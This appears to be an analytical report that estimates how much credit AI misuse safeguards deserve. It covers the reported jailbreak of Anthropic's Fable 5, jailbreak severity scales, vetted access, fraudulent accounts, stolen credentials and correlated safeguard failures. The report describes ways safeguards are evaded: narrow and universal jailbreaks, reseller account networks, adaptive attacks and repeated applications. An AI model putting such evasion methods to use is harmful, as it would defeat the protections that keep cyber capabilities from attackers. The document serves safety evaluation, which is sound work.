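Officials made stronger claims to the press. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the NSA believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government described the bypass as a way to give Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities, which Anthropic denied.

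David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's response matters for how much credit its safeguards should get because its safety argument relies on fixing jailbreaks quickly, although the company and the government had been talking for less than a day.

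Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same bypass. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

The best argument for the government's position came from a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, which pointed out in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. The public version was therefore acceptable only if its safeguards deserved a great deal of credit, and an easy jailbreak is a reason to doubt that they did.

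Officials published no test results, so outsiders cannot check how far the technique went. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's account of that judgement is public. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials reportedly told CAISI days before the launch to stop publishing its model evaluations.

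### The same tests against different attackers

The two sides may also have had different attackers in mind. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate and that people's patience follows an exponential distribution, as in the earlier worked example. FAR.AI's rule of thumb for a search that finds nothing then puts the average search time at no less than a third of the hours tested. The credit for stopping people from finding a universal jailbreak is:

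credit = average search time ÷ (average search time + average patience)

The table compares one person who is willing to spend 30 days on average with a team of ten who share the work and are willing to spend a year, assuming that a day is eight hours of searching and that the attackers are as skilled as the red team. Anthropic said only that the testing took thousands of hours, so the figure of 5,000 hours is a guess.

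| Hours tested without a universal jailbreak | Shortest average search at 95% confidence | Credit against one person | Credit against a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 hours | at least 58% | at least 1% |
| 5,000 | 1,667 hours | at least 87% | at least 5% |

The true credit could be much higher, since nobody knows how long it would take to find a universal jailbreak. But if the government was mainly concerned about foreign intelligence services, thousands of hours without finding one were less reassuring than they seem. FAR.AI later failed to find one for Fable 5, but that adds little reassurance because its test excluded adaptive attacks.

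### How much credit a narrow jailbreak removes

The Amazon finding wasn't universal, but a narrow jailbreak can also remove credit. Suppose a cyber attack has five steps, and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one alone and a 60% chance with the model's help. If every attacker has a jailbreak that opens up some of the steps, the credit is:

| Steps with the model's help | Chance that the attack succeeds | Credit |
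|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.49% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.97% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 52% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0% |

A jailbreak for one step removes only a minority of the credit, which supports Anthropic's distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks. But such a jailbreak still matters if the required credit is 99%, because the 3% of risk that gets through would be about three times what the threshold permits.

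The distinction also works less well for experts. A criminal group might be able to do four of the steps without a model but have only a 10% chance of finding a suitable vulnerability. If the model raises that chance to 60% and doesn't help with the other steps, a jailbreak that covers only vulnerability finding gives the group all the help the model can provide, so the safeguards get no credit against it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said at launch that people who could profit from cyber attacks would be motivated to get round the safeguards.

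A narrow jailbreak is also evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Amazon reported its bypass within two days of the launch, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. Earlier testers may have found similar bypasses and considered them minor, since Anthropic's headline result counts only universal jailbreaks. Estimating how much credit the safeguards should get against experts who need help with a single step would require Anthropic to publish how often testers found narrow jailbreaks and how long each took to find.

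### Harm compared with no AI or with other models

Anthropic's comparison with other models changes what counts as harm from Fable 5. Suppose attackers would succeed 10 times a year with no AI, 30 times with the other models already available, and 50 times with Fable 5 if it had no safeguards. Suppose also that a jailbreak makes Fable 5 only as useful to them as the other models, so that they succeed 30 times. The credit for the safeguards then depends on the baseline:

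| Baseline | Added by Fable 5 without safeguards | Added by jailbroken Fable 5 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Other available models | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A government deciding whether to withdraw one model needs to know what would change without it. In this example, withdrawing the jailbroken model would prevent no attacks, because attackers could use another. The comparison with no AI is the right one for deciding how strict the rules should be for all companies, since the government could restrict the other models too.

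Comparing a model only with other models can hide a large combined risk. If ten companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully claim that its own adds no risk beyond the other nine, even if attackers succeed 20 more times a year than they would without AI. Jassy's concern about all the leading models was of this kind. But the government restricted only Anthropic's two models, which makes sense only if officials believed that Fable 5 could do more than the rest.

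Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, but they don't rule out the jailbreak producing better results on harder targets. A more informative test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying model, so the fraction of these vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found when jailbroken would measure how much of the protected capability the jailbreak exposed. If it found five out of 100, the safeguards would have kept 95% of the extra capability out of reach on that test. Anthropic reports no such figure, though it says the jailbreak exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models.

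### What the new classifier's 99% measures

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic trained the classifier to stop that technique, so the figure shows that the fix worked, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards stop other techniques or variations of this one.

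Suppose the safeguards let through 4% of the unmitigated risk before the repair, and a quarter of that came from the reported technique. Blocking 99% of the technique's uses reduces the total to 3.01%, so credit rises from 96% to about 97%. The repair can't raise credit to 99%, because the other 3% comes from elsewhere.

Attackers could also adapt. Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request, which is fair to legitimate programmers but lets attackers know when to try something else. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested failed against attackers who adapted, so the new classifier also needs to be tested against such attackers.

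By Anthropic's own reasoning, the repair removed almost no risk, because other models could already do what it blocks. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.8 also answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so a blocked user may get the same help unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The drawback was more certain, as Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

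Credit based on the June classifiers may no longer apply either. On 1 September Anthropic released an upgraded model, Fable 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions at the same time. If the adjustment reduced the safety margin, some jailbreaks that used to work only on harmless requests could work on dangerous ones.

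### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. OpenAI wasn't in the initial group (Fortune, 2026). The early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

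| Axis | What the reviewer asks | What earns a low score | Related part of a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker models or common tools give the same help | Chance of success, and sometimes harm per success |
| Breadth | On how many different tasks or targets does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | Share of attacks and steps that it opens up |
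| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | Delay |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Share of attackers who have it |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would get this rating. If the government was right that the bypass gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, it would score high on capability gain, and also on the last two axes, given how easy Moussouris found the technique. The scale gives the two sides common terms, but they would still have to agree on what the jailbroken model could do before they could agree on a rating.

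Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak revealed a serious new vulnerability in widely used software or the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

### Turning severity levels into numbers

A risk estimate multiplies its terms, whereas the scale adds its scores. The two methods are equivalent if each extra point on an axis multiplies the risk by the same factor, because the scores then work like logarithms. Anthropic says that the levels are exponential, with each one "several times more serious than the last", but it doesn't define "several".

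The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that a critical jailbreak gives attackers all of the unmitigated risk back. The share that lower levels give back then depends on the factor between levels:

| Level | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Medium | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Low | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

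If the required credit is 99%, safeguards with a medium jailbreak open all year just meet the requirement with a factor of 10, but let through 11 times the permitted risk with a factor of 3.

A developer could combine these shares with the time each jailbreak stays open. For attacks that take a day or less, a high-severity jailbreak open for ten days a year would let through about 0.9% of the unmitigated risk with a factor of 3 and about 0.3% with a factor of 10. Two such jailbreaks in a year would break a 99% requirement with a factor of 3 but not with a factor of 10. For longer attacks, the calculation would also have to account for whether attackers can finish before the fix.

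A single level also leaves out information needed for a risk estimate. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and zero on the other two axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on each of the first two and 2 on each of the others. The first would help a skilled group that managed to obtain it, while the second would give many people a little help. Safeguards would therefore get different credit against each kind of attacker, so developers should publish the four scores as well as the level. Anyone who uses the level in an estimate shouldn't also multiply by the share of attackers who know the jailbreak, because the total already includes discoverability.

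The levels also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the vulnerability. If a developer converted levels directly into credit, its safeguards would seem to improve whenever other companies' models caught up, even if the safeguards stayed the same and total misuse increased. An estimate that uses the scale should state its date and the models in its baseline.

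The scale also covers only jailbreaks that someone has reported. To estimate a year's risk with it, a developer would also need to estimate how many jailbreaks of each level attackers find first and how long they keep them secret. Anthropic's new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 could supply some of the data, if the company publishes the number of reports at each level and the effort behind them.

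## Vetted access: what identity checks and account bans can be credited with

The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether its classifiers could keep dangerous capabilities from the public. For Mythos 5, released the same day, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards and limited access to users it selected. Any safeguard credit for that version has to come mostly from account vetting, for which there is much less evidence than for classifiers.

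### One model, two kinds of protection

Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives its strongest cyber models to organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress in Anthropic's cyber tests, although the testers didn't try to evade them. If Anthropic mistakenly gives an attacker access to Mythos 5, the attacker doesn't face those classifiers. The main remaining safeguard is monitoring, which Anthropic supports by keeping all Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days.

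The number of trusted users grew quickly. In April, when Anthropic had released only the earlier Mythos Preview, 40 companies had access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. By June, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. In August, Anthropic began working with partners to build the model into security products, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes.

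Releasing a model in a vetted version and a public version gives attackers two ways to get its help. Someone whom Anthropic refuses access to Mythos 5 can still try to jailbreak Fable 5. If vetting wrongly admits 1% of attackers and 1% of the rest jailbreak the public version, about 2% get the model's help, and the credit for the whole release is 98%. Cutting both failure rates to about 0.5% would raise the credit to 99%.

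The credit also differs by subject. For biology, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones on. A leaked account with this access would be of little use to someone planning a cyber attack.

### What the programmes check

Companies and individuals can now apply for looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two.

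| Tier | Who can apply | What the company asks for | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their registration details | Malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of security work, such as certifications or test reports | Penetration testing, exploit development |
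| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | From individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |

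All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that depend on the tier. In April, Anthropic had limited such a model to about 40 companies. By December, a person with a passport and a paid subscription could apply for one, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. Credit for how carefully Anthropic picked the first partners doesn't extend to these users. Credit for the new review wouldn't cover Glasswing members either, because they move into the strictest tier without needing new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

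An identity check can establish who a customer is, but not what the customer will do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how two levels of access handled a request to test an exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access offered defensive help instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, built the attack and tried it on a local system. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Daybreak's identity check covers only who is using the model.

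Some requirements also rely on customers' promises. Organisations applying for Red Team Access attest that they carry out background checks on staff and control the devices that staff use. Anthropic enforces other rules itself. For example, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access until it is back within the limit. A rule that the developer's own software enforces deserves more credit than a customer's promise.

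The programme descriptions don't give the share of malicious applicants whom reviewers turn away, which is the figure an estimate needs most. Until a developer measures it, the credit given to admission checks is a matter of judgement.

### Fraudulent accounts

The best public figures on evading account checks come from ordinary accounts, which face weaker checks than accounts in the trusted programmes. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. To open an account, a user needs a phone number from a supported location, and Anthropic doesn't accept numbers from internet phone services.

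Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to collect answers for training their own models. They got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

Anthropic published only the number of fraudulent accounts that got through, 24,000, so the share of attempts that the checks stopped is unknown. It would be 4% if people had tried to open 25,000 accounts and 99% if they had tried to open 2.4 million. The 24,000 also leaves out accounts that Anthropic never identified. The report does establish that a well-funded organisation could get as many accounts as it needed, so ordinary account checks should get close to zero credit against that kind of attacker.

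In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation, which was too late for the organisations already breached.

Repeated applications can weaken an access check. Anthropic gives people several attempts to prove their identity, and an organisation rejected from its Cyber Verification Program can apply again after seven days. If reviewers wrongly approved 5% of malicious applications and each decision were independent, an attacker who applied ten times, over about nine weeks, would have a 40% chance of getting in. If reviewers always reached the same decision about the same applicant, the chance would stay at 5%. The true figure depends on how much an attacker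 can change between applications and whether reviewers look up earlier ones.

### What Anthropic knew about its users in June

The June 2026 suspension showed a limit of Anthropic's account checks. Anthropic was ordered to shut out foreign nationals, but it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time," so it suspended access for everyone.

This is unsurprising for Fable 5, because a phone number shows roughly where someone is, not their nationality. The Mythos 5 case is more informative, since Anthropic had approved each partner and suspended them too. Most likely, Anthropic had vetted organisations and let them decide which employees would use the model. Credit for vetting at that time therefore shouldn't depend on Anthropic having known who the individual users were.

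The order took effect at once, leaving no time to ask partners for staff lists, so a few days' notice might have produced a better answer. Nationality is also a poor guide to whether someone intends harm. But an estimate made in June should have given account checks no credit for keeping citizens of particular countries away from either model. The identity documents Anthropic now requires would justify more credit, at least for the person who submits them. On Team plans, though, one approved application gives Defense Access to every user in the organisation.

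### What a ban costs the attacker

A ban reduces risk only if the developer notices the misuse in time and the attacker can't easily get another account. In the example of Clymer and colleagues, four bans cost the attacker three days each, which is worth 33% credit if people are willing to spend 30 days on average. Other ways of replacing an account give very different results:

| How the attacker replaces the account | Time for each | Delay from four bans | Credit |
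|---|---|---|---|
| Through a reseller (assumed time) | 1 working hour | half a day | 2% |
| New application for Defense Access | 2 days | 8 days | 23% |
| Example of Clymer and colleagues | 3 days | 12 days | 33% |
| New application for Red Team Access | 2 weeks | 56 days | 85% |

The two application times are Anthropic's review targets. The attacker would also need another identity or organisation that qualifies. For example, a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year. Bans are therefore worth much more in a vetted programme than on ordinary accounts, but an attacker who got several organisations approved in advance would lose almost no time to a ban.

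Attackers can also get around limits on the number of tries by using many accounts, and one reseller had 20,000. In the first section's example, a ban after five blocked requests cut an attacker's chance of getting one answer from 63% to about 5%. With 20 accounts, the attacker has a hundred tries again, and the chance returns to 63%.

The distillation campaigns suggest that accounts can also last a long time. The 24,000 accounts averaged over 650 exchanges each, more than six times the 100 answers in the worked example. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 per account. These figures may overstate how long an attacker's account would survive, because most of the requests looked harmless on their own, while questions about weapons would trigger classifiers. The comparison is closer for attackers who can ask only harmless-looking questions.

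When Anthropic bans an account in one of the resellers' networks, a new one replaces it. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect coordinated accounts and tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. The February report gives no numbers from after these changes, so it's unclear how much they helped.

### Whether traceability deters

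People who have given a company their passport may decide not to misuse its model, even if the company would never have caught them. This could be the largest benefit of vetting, since it would apply to people who never send a harmful request. It is also the hardest to measure, because a person who was deterred looks the same in the records as one who never intended harm.

Anthropic traced some of the distillation accounts, linking DeepSeek's to specific researchers and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But it did this with technical data about the requests rather than identity checks, and only after the exchanges had taken place. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

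This is weak evidence against deterrence in general. The companies probably thought their accounts were anonymous, and their staff had little to fear from American courts. An American penetration tester with a registered business has more to lose. Deterrence probably works best on people with legitimate careers, many of whom were unlikely to attack anyone anyway.

Tracing misuse also depends on records. Anthropic keeps data from the Cyber Verification Program to monitor for misuse, but customers who already have an exemption can use the programme without Anthropic storing their conversations. Anthropic would still know who these customers are but would have no conversations to search after an attack. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the exemption also covers the newest model in the series until Anthropic finishes a system that runs automated checks on data held by the customer.

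A developer could get some evidence of how much identity checks reduce misuse by comparing the rate of blocked harmful requests per user before and after introducing them. A fall would still be ambiguous, since some users might have moved to another company's model.

### Insiders and stolen credentials

Vetting an organisation doesn't remove the risk from its staff or from people who steal their credentials. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they used the credentials of a member of their online forum who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and that they kept using the model, though not for cyber attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence the access went beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. This may be the same case as the two weeks of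 contractor access described in Anthropic's August Risk Report, so an estimate that includes both could count one incident twice.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of misusing it or losing their credentials to someone who does. This rate is invented, but it shows how the number of users affects the risk:

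| Organisations | Users in each | People with access | Chance of at least one case in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 39% |
| 200 | 75 | 15,000 | 78% |

Limiting each organisation to 25 users instead of 75 cuts the expected number of cases by two thirds. The limits of 75 and 25 in Anthropic's upper tiers therefore deserve some credit, even though they don't identify malicious users. Defense Access has no default limit.

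These percentages aren't the share of unmitigated risk that remains, because that share also depends on the chance that leaked access reaches someone who wants to cause harm. The April leak apparently reached people who only wanted to try the model, but another leak may reach a criminal group that uses it for months.

Better account security helps against theft. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much harder to use. Anthropic's Defense Access customers can use only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use API keys at all. Until then, a thief gets at most a week from each stolen key, which would interrupt a long weapons project but might be enough to find one software vulnerability. Neither company's measure stops misuse by an employee who has their own login. Anthropic relies on monitoring to address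 that risk, along with background checks that it doesn't carry out itself.

Access can also spread through resale. OpenAI bans customers from sharing Daybreak access or building it into products for others. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude to do security work for clients, as long as the clients see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. It also considers whether an organisation might pass the capabilities on or be compelled to. These are sensible grounds for refusing a customer, but they work only if approved customers keep to the terms.

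### Bounding credit without a direct test

If attackers who can get past identity checks account for a share s of the unmitigated risk, the credit for vetting can't be higher than 1 − s. To claim 99% credit for vetting alone, a developer has to show that these attackers account for no more than 1% of the risk. That might be plausible for a danger that comes mainly from lone novices, but it is much less plausible for cyber attacks, where the most skilled attackers are state agencies and organised criminals, who can buy or steal accounts.

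The estimator can then set a low and a high credit for each kind of attacker. With invented figures:

| Attacker | Share of unmitigated risk | Low credit | High credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 40% | 80% | 99% |
| Criminal group | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| State agency | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| All attackers | 100% | 32% | 82% |

The range is wide, but it can still be enough to make some decisions. Vetting alone would fall short of a threshold that requires 90% credit even on the favourable assumptions, and would meet one that requires 30% even on the unfavourable assumptions. The developer would need to know more about its checks only if the requirement fell in between.

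A record without known misuse is weak evidence that vetting works. Suppose an auditor investigated all 200 organisations in a programme and found that three were fronts for attackers. Only 1.5% of members would be bad, but the credit for vetting depends on how many attackers applied. Vetting would have stopped 97% of them if 100 had applied, but only 25% if four had. Even an audit that found no bad members wouldn't justify a high credit unless the company also knew that attackers had tried to join.

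Developers could directly measure how often reviewers approve applicants with false identities by hiring testers to apply under them without the reviewers' knowledge. If reviewers rejected 300 such applications and approved none, FAR.AI's rule of thumb for searches that find nothing would give 95% confidence that they admit less than 1% of these applicants. The testers would have to submit convincing evidence of security work, and the developer would need legal clearance for them to use realistic false documents. The test would cover only the application process, so the developer would have to estimate the risk from insiders, stolen credentials and resale separately.

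## One estimate worked under different credit rules

Even a developer with a tested figure for every safeguard, vetting included, still has to combine the figures into one credit, and the way it does so can decide whether a model passes its threshold. Take an invented case. A model's unmitigated risk is 1 in 100 a year and the threshold is 1 in 10,000, so the developer needs 99% credit. Refusal training lets through 10% of misuse, the classifiers let through 5%, and account vetting lets through 20%. The developer multiplies:

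share let through = 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

residual risk = 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

The combined credit is 99.9%, and the residual risk is a tenth of the threshold. None of the three inputs looks exaggerated, since no safeguard gets more than 95% credit on its own. The combined figure comes from multiplying the shares that get past each safeguard. This is valid only if the percentages count attackers rather than prompts, every attacker faces all three safeguards, and getting past one safeguard doesn't make it easier to get past the others.

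### Prompts and campaigns

Suppose the classifiers' 5% comes from a test of single prompts, and each attacker makes 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, 92% of attackers get at least one prompt past the classifiers, so the classifiers stop only 8%. With the other two figures unchanged, the residual risk is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.20, or about 1 in 5,400, which is almost twice the threshold.

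| Attempts per attacker | Campaigns that get past the classifiers | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 23% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 14 | 51% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 1 in 5,000 |

The risk crosses the threshold at the fourteenth attempt. After 50 attempts it hardly rises, because the classifiers have almost no credit left and the other two safeguards still stop 98% of attackers. If account bans reliably shut attackers out after five attempts, the residual risk would be about a quarter of what it is after 50.

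To let through only 5% of campaigns with 50 attempts each, the classifiers would have to miss no more than about 1 prompt in 1,000. A developer that tests single prompts therefore needs a block rate of 99.9% to claim 95% credit.

This calculation still gives refusal training generous credit, because it treats the 10% as a share of attackers, such as those who ever find a jailbreak for the model itself. If the 10% also came from a test of single prompts, each prompt would have a 0.5% chance of getting past both safeguards, and 22% of attackers would succeed within 50 attempts. With vetting included, the residual risk would be about 1 in 2,300.

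### Traffic outside the safeguards

Now go back to the original figures and suppose that 2% of the model's traffic meets no safeguards at all, as happened with one safeguard when Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on its contractors' traffic. If attackers use each route in proportion to its traffic, the result is:

share let through = gap + (1 − gap) × share let through by the safeguards

With a 2% coverage gap and safeguards that let through 0.1%, 2.1% of the original risk remains, or about 1 in 4,800. Even perfect safeguards could not reduce it below 2% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 5,000, because the credit for all safeguards together can never be higher than the share of risk they cover.

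Cutting the share that the safeguards let through from 0.1% to zero would then lower the total risk by only about 5%. Halving the gap to 1% would lower it by almost half, to 1 in 9,100, which is still over the threshold. With these safeguards, the gap can be no more than 0.9% if the developer is to meet the threshold.

If attackers make 50 attempts each and 2% of traffic is uncovered, the residual risk is about 1 in 2,600. The two errors add rather than multiply because an attacker on an uncovered route doesn't need to retry.

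### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers have studied the third condition, that safeguards fail independently, for decades. Rausand's university lecture slides, *Risk Assessment*, define a common-cause failure as two or more items failing within a specified time because of a shared cause and a coupling factor. A coupling factor is whatever exposes the items to the same cause, such as a shared power supply or the same maintenance crew. In nuclear plants, such failures are the main reason backup systems are unavailable.

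The simplest way to include them in an estimate is the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, suggests. Beta is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other layers. If two layers each fail with probability q, then approximately:

chance that both fail = beta × q + ((1 − beta) × q)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause defeats both layers at once, and the second is the chance that both fail separately. If each layer fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. If a fifth of each layer's failures come from the shared cause, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.16%, so both fail 1.16% of the time, more than four times as often.

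| Beta | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

If failures are independent, a third layer cuts the chance of total failure by a factor of 20. With a beta of 20% it hardly helps, because the shared cause makes the new layer fail too. This result comes partly from the model's simplifying assumption that beta is the same however many layers there are. A third layer of a quite different kind might not be affected by the shared cause.

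In the invented release, a jailbreak that disguises the purpose of a request is a likely shared cause of failure. It could mislead both the model and the classifiers, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. Suppose a fifth of the classifiers' failures, or 1% of all misuse, also get past refusal training for this reason. The two safeguards together then let through about 1.4% of misuse instead of 0.5%. With vetting unchanged, the residual risk is about 1 in 37,000, still well under the threshold. Even if everything that got past the classifiers also got past refusal training, the residual risk would be exactly 1 in 10,000.

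The estimated risk is higher if the shared cause also defeats vetting. An attacker with the money or contacts to get a working jailbreak may also be able to buy an approved account. If the same 1% of misuse gets past all three safeguards, that alone reaches the permitted risk, and separate failures raise the total to about 1 in 9,400.

Safeguards can also fail together without any single event in common, simply because some attackers are better at everything. The table keeps the average for each safeguard at its original value but divides attackers into two groups:

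| Attackers | Share of attackers | Get past refusal training | Get past classifiers | Get past vetting | Get past all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90% | 5% | 1% | 15% | 0.0075% |
| Skilled attackers | 10% | 55% | 41% | 65% | 14.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1.5% |

Multiplying the three averages in the last row gives 0.1%, but the true share is almost 15 times as high, and the residual risk is about 1 in 6,800. Within each group the safeguards fail independently, and every average matches the developer's figure. The estimate is wrong only because the developer multiplied averages across people with different abilities. The table assumes that every attacker accounts for an equal share of the unmitigated risk. Skilled attackers probably account for more, which would make the residual risk higher.

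Nobody has published a beta for AI safeguards. Engineers who model software have a similar problem because there is too little operating data on shared failures. But a developer can measure the overlap between two safeguards. Suppose it replays 1,000 attacks that succeeded on the unprotected model, and 50 get past each safeguard alone. If the safeguards were independent, both would miss two or three of the attacks. If both miss the same 12, beta is about 20%. This test requires versions of the system with each safeguard switched off, like the ones OpenAI gave SecureBio.

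The answer also depends on which failures the developer records. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* compares several definitions. One from the nuclear industry covers any faults that exist in two or more components at about the same time because of a shared cause, while the definition in IEC 61508 covers only those that make the whole system fail. Under the IEC 61508 definition, a jailbreak that beat both the model and the classifiers would not count if vetting had kept the attacker out. The nuclear definition is more useful for estimating beta, because using it reveals a shared weakness before anyone has exploited it.

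### How process plants limit credit

Chemical plants and refineries have rules about when a safeguard may receive any credit. In layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, engineers start from an event such as a stuck valve, list the safeguards, or layers, that could keep it from causing an accident, and assign each one a risk reduction factor. A factor of 10 means the layer fails one time in ten, which is 90% credit. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, explains that the fewer independent layers a plant has, the more risk reduction its dedicated safety system must provide.

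Most safeguards in a plant don't qualify for credit. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, lists seven attributes that the Center for Chemical Process Safety proposes for an independent protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Functionality, for example, requires the layer to work in every operating mode in which the accident could happen and to respond in time, even when other layers have failed. A safeguard that runs on only some of an AI model's traffic would not meet this requirement.

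GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, the documentation for software that plants use for LOPA, describes a default checklist that turns similar ideas into conditions. A safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it is independent of the event that starts the accident, testable by an industry standard, specific to the hazard, and capable and available at least 90% of the time. Users can edit the checklist in the software's settings, so its strictness can vary by company. GE's *LOPA Workflow* traces the requirements for independence, specificity, dependability and auditability to IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants.

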